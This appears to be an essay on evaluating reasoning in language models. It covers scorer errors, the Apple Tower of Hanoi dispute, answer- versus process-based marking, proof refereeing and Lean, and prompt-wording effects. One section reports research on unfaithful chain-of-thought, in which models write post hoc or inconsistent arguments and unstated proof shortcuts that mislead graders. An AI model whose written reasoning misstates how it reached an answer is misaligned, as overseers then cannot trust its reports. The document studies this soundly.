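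The right repair depends on where the error is. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two earlier fixes, from January 2026. One problem had an error in its scorer, so Epoch could re-mark the models' old answers. The other had an error in the question, so the models had answered the wrong question and Epoch had to run them again.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

A scorer can also follow its rules perfectly, with a correct key, and still leave people arguing about the verdict, because the test accepts an answer in only one form. The best-known case comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long working-out before they answer, on four puzzles that they could make harder step by step:

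- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
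- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The model had to write out every move. A program searched the model's text for a list of moves in the required form, and a simulator then carried them out one by one. The list didn't have to be the shortest possible, but a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

For Tower of Hanoi, that list grows quickly. To move *n* disks, a solver has to move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, and ten take 1,023.

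The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. On Tower of Hanoi the collapse began at seven or eight disks. On River Crossing most models failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less working-out, although they had plenty of room left. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He argued that even the newest reasoning models "fail to reason beyond the distribution reliably", meaning that they can't reliably reason about problems unlike those in their training data.

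### Too many moves to write down

The main reply came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted largely by the language model Claude Opus, argued that the test had measured the models' ability to write long lists. Models produce text in tokens, which are short chunks of a word or a few characters, and Shojaee and colleagues had allowed at most 64,000 per reply. Lawsen estimated 10 tokens per move. The last column below adds the chance of a flawless list for an imaginary model that gets each move right 99% of the time:

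| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0 |

With 13 or more disks, a full list of moves doesn't fit within the output limit, so a fail there isn't evidence about reasoning. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped every Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that accuracy collapsed at seven or eight disks, where the list fits easily, and that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models were ending their lists early rather than running out of room. One model's output included the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".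 Stopping early explains why a list is unfinished, but not why it has an illegal move near the start.

The last column of the table offers a better explanation for the sudden collapse. A model with a small, constant chance of a slip would go from usually succeeding to almost always failing when a few disks are added, without getting any worse at choosing a move. Shojaee and colleagues replied to a version of this argument by setting DeepSeek-R1 to always choose its most probable next token. It still collapsed, at eight disks. This rules out random choice as the cause, but a model's most probable move can also be wrong. Their stronger evidence is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If the chance of a slip were constant, the first error should come at about the same point in both. The larger puzzle seems to have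 made each move harder for the model.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of the answers explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached, so no reply was long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving the disks back and forth without finishing. The output limit was therefore a real flaw in the largest puzzles, but it didn't cause the collapse.

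### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was much more damaging. The original study included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that held three people, which have no solution. A model that correctly replied that the crossing was impossible would have scored zero. No change to the scorer could have fixed this, because the required list of moves doesn't exist.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs and said their finding survived because the models had already failed with three. That is a fair claim about the models they tested. But when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, it had little trouble with a two-person boat, which Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs. It also solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but had much more difficulty with four or five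 pairs and a three-person boat.

The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds because the puzzle takes hardly any planning. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone across in 197 crossings without breaking any rule. The puzzles with a three-person boat are shorter but leave very few safe moves. Gemini could write a long list of moves when the pattern was simple, which is further evidence that length was not the main obstacle.

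### A program instead of a list

Lawsen also changed the answer format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 had to solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks by writing a Lua program that would print all 32,767 moves. The models wrote correct programs with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admitted to running too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions.

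So a model that fails at eight disks under one format passes at 15 under another. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the standard solution was probably in the models' training data, so a model could reproduce the program without working anything out. They compared using tools to using software in an exam on integration by hand, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands the method. This is a good objection to treating the program as proof of reasoning, but it also applies to the list. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) argues that asking for the whole list at once may favour memorized solutions, in which case some passes on small puzzles were false passes.

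Another of Apple's experiments helps reconcile the two results. Shojaee and colleagues put the method for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, and performance still collapsed at about the same point. Lawsen's programs suggest that the models could already produce the method, so supplying it would hardly help. Both results fit a model that can produce the method but can't carry out hundreds of moves without a mistake. The same experiment on Checker Jumping is weaker evidence, because the method supplied was a trial-and-error search, which left the model to find the right moves itself.

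Whether these models passed therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. The fail at eight disks was fair if the claim is that a model can carry out a long procedure accurately without tools. It was probably a false fail if the claim is that the model knows how to solve the puzzle, because the list was the wrong format for testing that. Neither format can show that a model would have discovered the method. *LEAD* (2026) explicitly tests only the narrower claim, by giving the model the best strategy and checking whether it can carry it out.

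The collapse has recurred with newer models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found sharp drops, often of more than 50%. They reasoned that a model that follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, and took the sudden drops as a sign of brittle shortcuts. But they also noted that small errors multiply over a long solution, which is enough to produce a sudden drop. The model could therefore lack a method, or it could follow one with occasional slips.

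### Correcting the invented score

The invented test has short answers, so its marking problems are easier to fix. The evaluator reads the 16 answers that the scorer rejected and finds that seven were right. The scorer had rejected five of them because of their formatting. In three, it stopped reading at the comma and read 1,250 as 1. In the fourth, the model had written the number in words, and in the fifth, the scorer took 168 from the sentence about the baker's rolls. The scorer had rejected the other two because the evaluator had mistyped the key. The corrected score is 84 + 5 + 2 = 91, so the model passes.

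At this point it would be tempting to stop. But the evaluator has looked only where errors could have cost the model marks, so the score could only go up. The full calculation is

true score = marked right + right answers rejected − wrong answers accepted.

A scorer may accept a wrong answer because, for example, the model made the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, or because the scorer picked up a number from the working that the model later abandoned. If two of the 84 accepted answers were wrong, the true score would be 89, and the model would fail. Someone hoping for a fail could make the opposite mistake by checking only the 84. In both cases the total would be biased even if every correction was justified.

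So the evaluator solves all 100 problems again and checks every answer against the new solutions, without looking at the original marks. All 84 accepted answers are right, so the score of 91 stands. On a test with thousands of items, checking a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected answers would be enough. The evaluator also runs the repaired scorer on all 100 answers, because a rule that accepts more right answers may also accept wrong ones. For example, a scorer that deletes commas would read "7, 3" as 73.

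The two wrong keys did not affect the pass mark, the adults' average of 90, because the evaluator had marked the adults' papers from a handwritten key and made the typing errors later, when copying it into the scorer. If the handwritten key had also been wrong, the adults who solved those two problems would have lost marks too. If nine in ten of them had solved each one, their corrected average would be 91.8, and a model with 91 would fail.

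## Whether the reasoning must be right as well as the answer

The corrected score of 91 counts only the model's final answers. The evaluator in the invented example also checks the model's written working and finds that four of the 91 right answers rest on an invalid step. In one of those problems, a school buys 23 boxes of 16 pencils and hands out 148. The model wrote that 23 × 16 is 358 and that 358 − 148 is 220. Both calculations are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the final answer of 220 is right. If the four answers lose their marks, the score falls to 87 and the model fails.

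### What each kind of marking is good for

*Answer-based marking* gives credit for a right final answer, however the model reached it. *Process-based marking* also requires the steps to be sound.

Marking only answers is quick and, with a sound key and scorer, objective. A program can mark thousands of answers in seconds, and two evaluators with the same key get the same score. Many users need only the answer. Someone who wants to know how many pencils are left, for example, can use the 220 whatever the working looks like. Judging the steps can take far more time. The First Proof project gives AI systems research problems whose solutions mathematicians have not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 mathematicians met for two days in June 2026 to judge 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time for each.

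The reasoning is worth checking because a right answer can come from a guess, from memory or from errors that cancel, and a model that got it that way may fail on the next problem. Guessing matters most when there are few possible answers. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, tested six models on PrOntoQA, a program that generates true-or-false logic puzzles. A model might be told that every cat is an insect, that every insect is metallic and that Rex is a cat, and have to decide whether Rex is metallic. With no instructions about method, the December 2023 version of GPT-4 replied with an average of 1.8 tokens, in effect just "True" or "False", and was right 83% of the time. If it worked out some answers and guessed the rest at random, it would have worked out 66% and guessed 34%, half of them correctly, so about one in five of its right answers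 would have been luck.

McGinness and Baumgartner also used software to check whether longer replies contained every step of a correct proof. Replies with correct reasoning were more likely to reach the right conclusion, so a right answer is some evidence of correct reasoning. How strong that evidence looks depends on what counts as a correct proof. When Saparov and He introduced PrOntoQA in 2023, they found that right answers correlated only weakly with perfect proofs, but much more strongly with proofs that were allowed to skip steps.

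The gap was much wider on problems that require a full proof. In *Proof or Bluff?* (spring 2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 25% of the points and every other model less than 5%, although such models were already doing well in competitions marked by final answer. Models have since become much better at writing proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how to train a model for gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires proofs.

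### The argument for reading the steps

Nwadike and colleagues, who define reasoning as a search, want evaluators to judge the written steps as well as the answer. They propose two standards. Steps are *valid* if each follows from what came before, and *faithful* if they show how the model actually reached the answer.

Nwadike and colleagues argue that an evaluator who wants to see how a model reasons through a hard enough problem should look at the text it writes. A model does only a fixed amount of computation to produce each token, so it can't carry out a search of unlimited length inside one token. It can get around this by writing down an intermediate result, reading it back and continuing, so on a hard enough problem the search has to pass through the text. They add that looking at the reasoning is also useful in practice, because a developer can't tell from a wrong answer alone which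 step failed.

The practical reason is sound, but it applies to repairing a model, and an evaluator who has to give a verdict may not need it. The argument from computation doesn't cover short problems, which a model may solve before it writes anything, as GPT-4's one-word replies suggest. Even when a model needs the text, it may not use the text the way a person would read it. It could write a respectable argument while something else determines the answer. The argument from computation gives evaluators a reason to read the working, but they need experiments to find out whether the working shows how the model reached its answer.

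### When the written steps didn't produce the answer

In a simple experiment, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut models' reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer stops changing before the reasoning ends, the model had probably already reached it, and the remaining steps were *post hoc*, meaning they came after the answer. Post hoc steps can still correctly explain why the answer is right.

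The pencil problem raises the same suspicion without any experiment. Subtracting 148 from 358 gives 210, but the model answered 220, which is what the correct product would have given. The model may not have used the written 358 to get its answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in ordinary questions, without planting hints or editing the model's text. They asked models to compare two things, and separately asked the same question with the order reversed. In one pair, they asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the answers are no and yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, but it also answered no to the second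 in 126 of 200. In one reply to the first question, it gave a sensible argument about hemispheres. In one of its wrong replies to the second, it instead argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The full experiment had 4,834 pairs, and 15 models answered each question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
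- On questions of that type, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one where that leaning pointed to the wrong answer.

By this measure, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini and 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rates were much lower for reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

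Reversing a question might lead a model to recall different facts, which would make it inconsistent without making its reasoning unfaithful. But this can't explain about 18% of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, in which the argument changed and the recalled facts did not. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their questions were still ambiguous. The best models' rates of unfaithful pairs are lower than that, so they are hard to interpret. The test also can't detect a model that gives consistent answers for reasons it never states.

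Their second experiment is more relevant to marking because it looked only at right answers. They used 215 problems from the Putnam, a hard American university competition, leaving out those with easily guessed answers. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The answer is *n* = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for *n* = 1 and tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then said that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger *n*, though no number of failed examples could show that. In a separate chat, the same model recognized the step as invalid.

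Such shortcuts tended to recur on the same problems. When Arcuschin and colleagues ran new attempts at problems where they had confirmed a shortcut, 65% contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. Marking only the answers would give all of these attempts full marks.

Whether unfaithful working matters depends on the claim being tested. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it, so an evaluator testing whether a model can write proofs needs to check only validity. A valid argument isn't enough to show that the model reached its answer by reasoning, because the model might have written the argument afterwards. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for discounting an unreliable answer than for certifying a good one.

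### How much a proof may leave out

Even validity depends partly on convention, since every proof written for people leaves something out. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses two standards for different tests. Under its olympiad standard, a proof fails if it lacks a nontrivial argument that the result needs, even if the final answer is right and the intended strategy is obvious. Under its standard for First Proof problems, an expert's sketch is enough. A missing argument is a minor fault if the author states the needed claim and gives a plausible way to prove it, and the grader finds no specific reason why that would fail. The same proof could therefore fail as an olympiad solution but pass as a research proof.

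Some tests require working only on certain questions. *PHYRD* (2026), a test of theoretical physics, does not give full credit for a correct formula alone if the question also asked for its derivation, but it accepts any valid derivation. It also does not penalize an error that the model explicitly corrects. A marker who applied this rule to the pencil problem would still have to reject the model's response, because the model never corrected the 358.

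### "Six or seven" of ten

The June 2026 round of First Proof shows how these choices affect a headline score. Mathematicians supplied ten problems they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. They had tried the problems on several models with a 30-minute limit, and no model had solved any of them. The organizers then ran ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by university teams themselves. Each system had 24 hours, one submission per problem and no human help.

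Two or three referees judged each solution without knowing which system had produced it. They rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit for rejection, and an editorial board combined their reports into one verdict. The top two ratings counted as a pass. When referees were unsure whether a mathematical gap was minor or major, the organizers told them to consider whether they would be so confident that a specialist could fix it that they wouldn't need to see the correction.

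The board's published decisions give these totals, depending on where one draws the line:

| System | Flawless only | Flawless or minor revisions (pass) | Major revisions also counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Princeton harness | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A pass meant that the mathematics was right or nearly right, and little else. The organizers ruled that a correct, comprehensible solution couldn't be graded below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. Several solutions to Problem 2 passed even though they reused a published paper's argument, and even its labels, without proper credit, which would have counted as plagiarism from a human author.

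Problem 5 was to prove or disprove that a certain random process has at most one stable long-run distribution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly claimed that it does, but the model used a cited result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. All three referees recommended rejection. A scorer who checked only whether the model chose "prove" or "disprove" would have marked the answer right.

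In *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Howlett (2026) gave the best system "six or seven" of ten and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro four to five, and attributed the uncertainty to answers on the edge of "accept with minor revisions". The published decisions suggest a different explanation, at least for the best system, ProofCouncil. It passed six problems and failed three, none of them narrowly. It submitted nothing on Problem 6 because errors from OpenAI's servers continued past the harness's time limit. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 6 came from a separate retry, and the referees found it essentially flawless. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have matched it, since ProofCouncil used the same model and did at least as well on every other problem. Counting Problem 6 or leaving it out would account for both of Howlett's ranges.

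Other accounts also differ on ProofCouncil's June score. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported six. First Proof (2026) later announced that ProofCouncil had reached nine in October, two more than before, which implies seven in June. Six is the right score for the system as it ran, but the blank answer caused by a server error was probably a false fail as a measure of mathematical ability. If the pass mark had been seven, that error would have decided whether the system passed.

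For the October round, the organizers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. They also introduced negative marks for wrong proofs, so a wrong proof scored worse than a blank, which earned zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports nine passes for ProofCouncil and seven for GPT-6 Astra, and warns against combining these results with those from June because both the problems and the marking had changed.

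### Models as referees

Many developers use models to grade proofs because there aren't enough mathematicians available for every test. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, three models from different companies score each olympiad proof from 0 to 7. If their scores are too far apart, they grade the proof again after seeing one another's assessments, and the lowest new score counts. A problem is considered solved only if its proof gets full marks.

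*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) reports errors that model graders made in its own harness, where one model writes a proof and another criticizes it. The critic accepted a wrong proof of Problem 8 and rejected the solution to Problem 3 at every stage, although the human referees passed it. On Problem 10, a critic that had followed the proof through several drafts accepted it seven times. A copy that hadn't seen the earlier discussion rejected it every time, and the referees also found it incomplete.

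The team then asked GPT-5.5 Pro to grade the incorrect proof of Problem 8. Given only the proof, the model flagged the weak point but called for minor revisions, which would have been a pass. When it was also given the human solution, it changed its verdict to major revisions. A model grader seems to need a reference proof, much as a scorer needs an answer key, even though a valid proof may look nothing like the reference.

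These errors make some later claims hard to compare. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that its system, Ansatz, passed all ten June problems. A model verifier accepted nine of the solutions, and the tenth was a partial result that counted as a pass under the study's own criterion. The human solutions had also been public since June. Ten passes under these conditions may or may not be a better result than six passes from the referees.

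### What a proof checker certifies

Software can check a proof much more reliably if the proof is written in a formal language. The core of Lean, a widely used program for this, is called the *kernel*. It either accepts a proof or rejects it, and no step can rest on "standard arguments". Lean can also list every axiom that a proof depends on, which matters because an author can fill a gap with the placeholder "sorry" or assume an unproved statement as an axiom. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) gave only partial credit to formal proofs that brought in known theorems in either way.

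An accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from the listed axioms. People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. Lean's natural numbers, for instance, have no negatives, so Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0. Suppose someone wants to prove that a bakery never sells more rolls than it made, and writes this as "rolls made minus rolls sold is at least 0". Lean would accept a proof of that statement even if the bakery had sold more rolls than it made.

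In practice, a valid proof can solve a different problem from the one posed. In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated results on 372 open mathematics problems, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Prose proofs can have the same fault. When researchers reviewed 21 ProofCouncil solutions to their own problems, they found that two correctly solved an easier problem than the one intended.

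The best protection is to settle the statement first. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), mathematicians had fixed the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in public before the AI-assisted proof appeared. Sutherland then connected the result to separately formalized inequalities in ordinary arithmetic, which don't mention the zeros that the hypothesis is about. That check would probably have exposed a mistake in the formal definition of those zeros.

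A test can build in the same protection by requiring formal proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and requires a proof or disproof of each in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other systems solved none. Once the problems are correctly stated in Lean, this kind of test is as strict as process-based marking and nearly as easy to mark as an answer-based test. But it also tests whether a model can write Lean, so a model that found a proof but couldn't formalize it would wrongly fail.

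### The score of 87

Checking the reasoning in the invented test doesn't require Lean. A simple program could catch the error in 23 × 16 = 358, and a person can check whether the model set up each calculation correctly. The evaluator found the four invalid steps by reading the working for all 91 right answers.

This doesn't mean the model failed. The pass mark of 90 is the adults' average number of right answers, and the evaluator never checked their reasoning. Comparing 87 with 90 would hold the model to a stricter standard than the people it is supposed to match. The planned announcement says that the model solves such problems as well as the tested adults did on average, and the fair comparison for that claim is 91 with 90.

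If the evaluator wants to claim that the model also reasons through the problems as soundly as the adults, the adults' papers must be marked just as strictly, because some adults will also have made errors that cancelled out. If the adults lose three marks or more on average, the strict pass mark falls to 87 or below, and the model still passes. If they lose only one or two, it fails. Even strict marking assesses only the working that the model wrote down, which may not be how it got the answer in the pencil problem.

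## How the wording of the prompt changes the result

Even after an evaluator has decided how to mark answers, rewording the questions can change the score. In June 2022, people reached opposite conclusions about the same model because they had worded their prompts differently.

### Nonsense questions

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender put absurd questions to GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, and published its replies in The Economist. GPT-3 gave the world record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes, and dated the Golden Gate Bridge's second journey across Egypt to October 2016. Hofstadter and Bender took such replies as evidence of a "mind-boggling hollowness" in the model. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalls a wider argument in which Hofstadter, Pinker, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis were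 more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

A LessWrong forum user, rictic, tried a different prompt, which told GPT-3 to answer questions about real events and reply "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 now gave that reply to several absurd questions, including one about Egypt's second journey across the Golden Gate Bridge, but still answered ordinary ones, such as how tall Barack Obama is.

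The phrase "yo be real" came from Nick Cammarata of OpenAI, who had used it in an earlier exchange about GPT-3. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, a blog post, describes a test of Cammarata's prompt with more examples added. GPT-3 treated 14 of 15 nonsense questions as nonsense and 29 of 36 sensible questions as sensible. Some of its errors came from the examples. It rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", and the blogger noticed that both example questions beginning with "How" were nonsense. GPT-3 answered correctly after two sensible "How" questions were added to the prompt, and the total of 29 includes that second try. Another example asked where rocks learn to play the piano, and GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when the blogger asked where people learn to play the piano.

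Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, which is not the same as separating sense from nonsense. Davis changed rictic's prompt in two ways. The new prompt allowed a third reply, "I don't know", for meaningful questions that GPT-3 couldn't answer, and it gave one example of each kind of reply. Davis then asked 25 questions and published every result:

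| GPT-3's reply | Questions | Details |
|---|---|---|
| "Yo be real" | 4 | Three were meaningful, such as whether there are as many muses as planets |
| "I don't know" | 14 | Several were easy, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet |
| An answer | 7 | Five right, two wrong |

Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance at telling the three kinds of question apart, but not reliably. Nearly all the questions were meaningful, and the test shows that GPT-3 sometimes rejected sensible ones. It can't show how often GPT-3 would have missed real nonsense, because only one question, which asked for the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster, was clearly nonsense.

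Davis also put some of the questions to GPT-3 with rictic's exact prompt. This differed from the earlier prompt by only one option, but that was enough to make GPT-3 give wrong answers where it had previously replied "I don't know".

Hofstadter and Bender could fairly conclude that GPT-3, given no warning, would treat an absurd question as a serious one. This matters to anyone who asks a question without realising that it rests on a mistake. They couldn't conclude that nothing in the model distinguished absurd questions from ordinary ones, because rictic's prompt brought out some such distinction. But that prompt also made the task easier, as a teacher does by telling a class that some exam questions are tricks. A student who understands the subject can spot a trick question without the warning, but once warned, even a student who doesn't understand it can pick out the questions that look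 odd. Davis's three wrong rejections look more like the result of picking out odd-looking questions than of understanding them.

*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* concludes that one can prove GPT-3 knows how to do something but not that it doesn't, because a slightly different prompt might work much better. People often state this as the maxim that sampling a model's replies can show the presence of knowledge but not its absence.

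A success shows that the model can do a task only if the prompt didn't do the task for it, and someone who tries enough prompts will eventually find one that reveals the answer or leads the model to it by luck. Failures never prove that the model can't do the task, but they are still evidence. Suppose an evaluator picks 30 prompts at random from those a sensible person might write, and all 30 fail. If one such prompt in ten worked, this would happen only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). A prompt that works may still exist, but people who use the model in ordinary ways will rarely find it.

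### Asking for the steps

The best-known change of wording is *step-by-step prompting*, also called chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?* describes its two original forms. In 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google gave models one or more problems with the reasoning written out, followed by a new problem, and the models continued in the same style. A prompt with examples like these is called *few-shot*. Kojima and colleagues then used a prompt with no examples, called *zero-shot*, and added the sentence "Let's think step by step". Both methods greatly improved scores on several reasoning tests.

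Chain-of-thought prompts, which lead a model to write out its reasoning steps, at first helped only large models. According to a table of past claims in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), Wei and colleagues saw a benefit only at about 100 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Most models with under 10 billion parameters did worse with worked examples. Kojima and colleagues also found that the gains grew with size. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the necessary size has since been falling, partly because developers now train models to write out steps.

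Van Duijn and colleagues add that the bare sentence often helps less than worked examples written for the task. But the person who writes those examples often has to know how to solve the problem already, and may show the model the method, which is a drawback in a test. An example about a florist who fills 9 buckets with 20 tulips each and sells 60 would show the model every step needed for the baker problem.

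*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how models reason, largely agrees with Nwadike and colleagues that writing helps because it lets a model do more computation than it can fit into one token. A model that has to answer the baker problem at once must get from "14 trays of 12" to 73 within that limit. If it first writes 168, it can read that number back and then only has to subtract 95. This explanation is plausible, though *Can Large Language Models Reason?* cautions that researchers have many hypotheses and no definitive answer.

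If the account is right, written steps should help most on problems with intermediate results worth writing down. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 with relevant data, which gave 1,218 comparisons between step-by-step prompting and direct answers. Step-by-step prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols (such as sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, it raised the average score from 56.1 to 56.8.

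Sprague and colleagues then ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions themselves and saw the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, as much as 95% of the total gain came from cases where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. An evaluator testing knowledge of history can therefore worry much less about this part of the prompt than one testing arithmetic.

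They also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. In the baker problem, the plan is to multiply and then subtract, and carrying it out means doing the arithmetic. Step-by-step prompting helped mainly with carrying out the plan, and models did better still when they wrote the plan and a separate program did the calculations. So when a model's score jumps after someone adds "Let's think step by step", the model is most likely making fewer calculation errors. Whether that counts as better reasoning depends on the claim being tested, as it did when the evaluator considered giving the model a calculator.

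### Models that write steps without being asked

Many newer models write out their steps without being told to. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) points out that developers train them on many step-by-step examples, and suggests that the instruction to reason step by step may now get in the way. According to Ariel and colleagues, a second *Prompting Science Report* from the Wharton School (2025) found that the instruction made a negligible difference to reasoning models but still helped other models, especially older or smaller ones. The benefit to smaller models seems to contradict Wei and colleagues' finding that the instruction helped only large ones.

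Ariel and colleagues trace part of the conflict to the comparison. The gain from step-by-step prompting is the score with steps minus the score without them. But in 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, nothing stopped the model from writing steps in the "without" condition. To see how much this mattered, they tested 29 models under three conditions:

- In the step-by-step condition, the prompt included "Let's think step by step".
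- In the *requested* condition, the prompt asked for the final answer alone, without any working.
- In the *forced* condition, the researchers wrote the opening of the final answer into the model's reply and cut the model off after 16 more tokens.

In the requested condition, the models' answers ran past 16 tokens on 43% of the GSM8K word problems on average, with individual models ranging from 0% to 100%. A language model judge, which agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, found at least one real reasoning step in 63% of those long answers. Most of the rest only added text, such as a restatement of the question. Even when the prompt ended "Do not show any working under any circumstances", the models gave long answers a third of the time.

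This changes the measured gain a great deal. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off, was the most accurate of all the models they tested on mathematics. On 398 competition problems, step-by-step prompting raised its score by 2.7 points over its requested answers and 16.0 over its forced ones. Let *w* be the share of requested answers that run long. If long answers score like step-by-step answers and short ones like forced answers, then

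gain over requested answers = (1 − *w*) × gain over forced answers.

For Qwen4-Max, *w* was 79%, so the formula gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. An evaluator who saw only the 2.7 might conclude that the model hardly needs to write anything down, even though it had been doing so all along.

In about one pair of models in five, switching from requested to forced answers also reversed which model gained more from step-by-step prompting. On GSM8K, models with higher direct-answer scores tended to gain less with requested answers and more with forced ones. This probably explains some of the disagreement over whether strong or weak models benefit, but it can't explain all of it, because Wei and colleagues tested much older models, which had less training in writing out steps. The formula didn't help on HotpotQA, where the model combines facts from Wikipedia passages,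 because a long answer there was often just a long name. Step-by-step prompting added little on that test anyway, with a median gain of 0.7 points.

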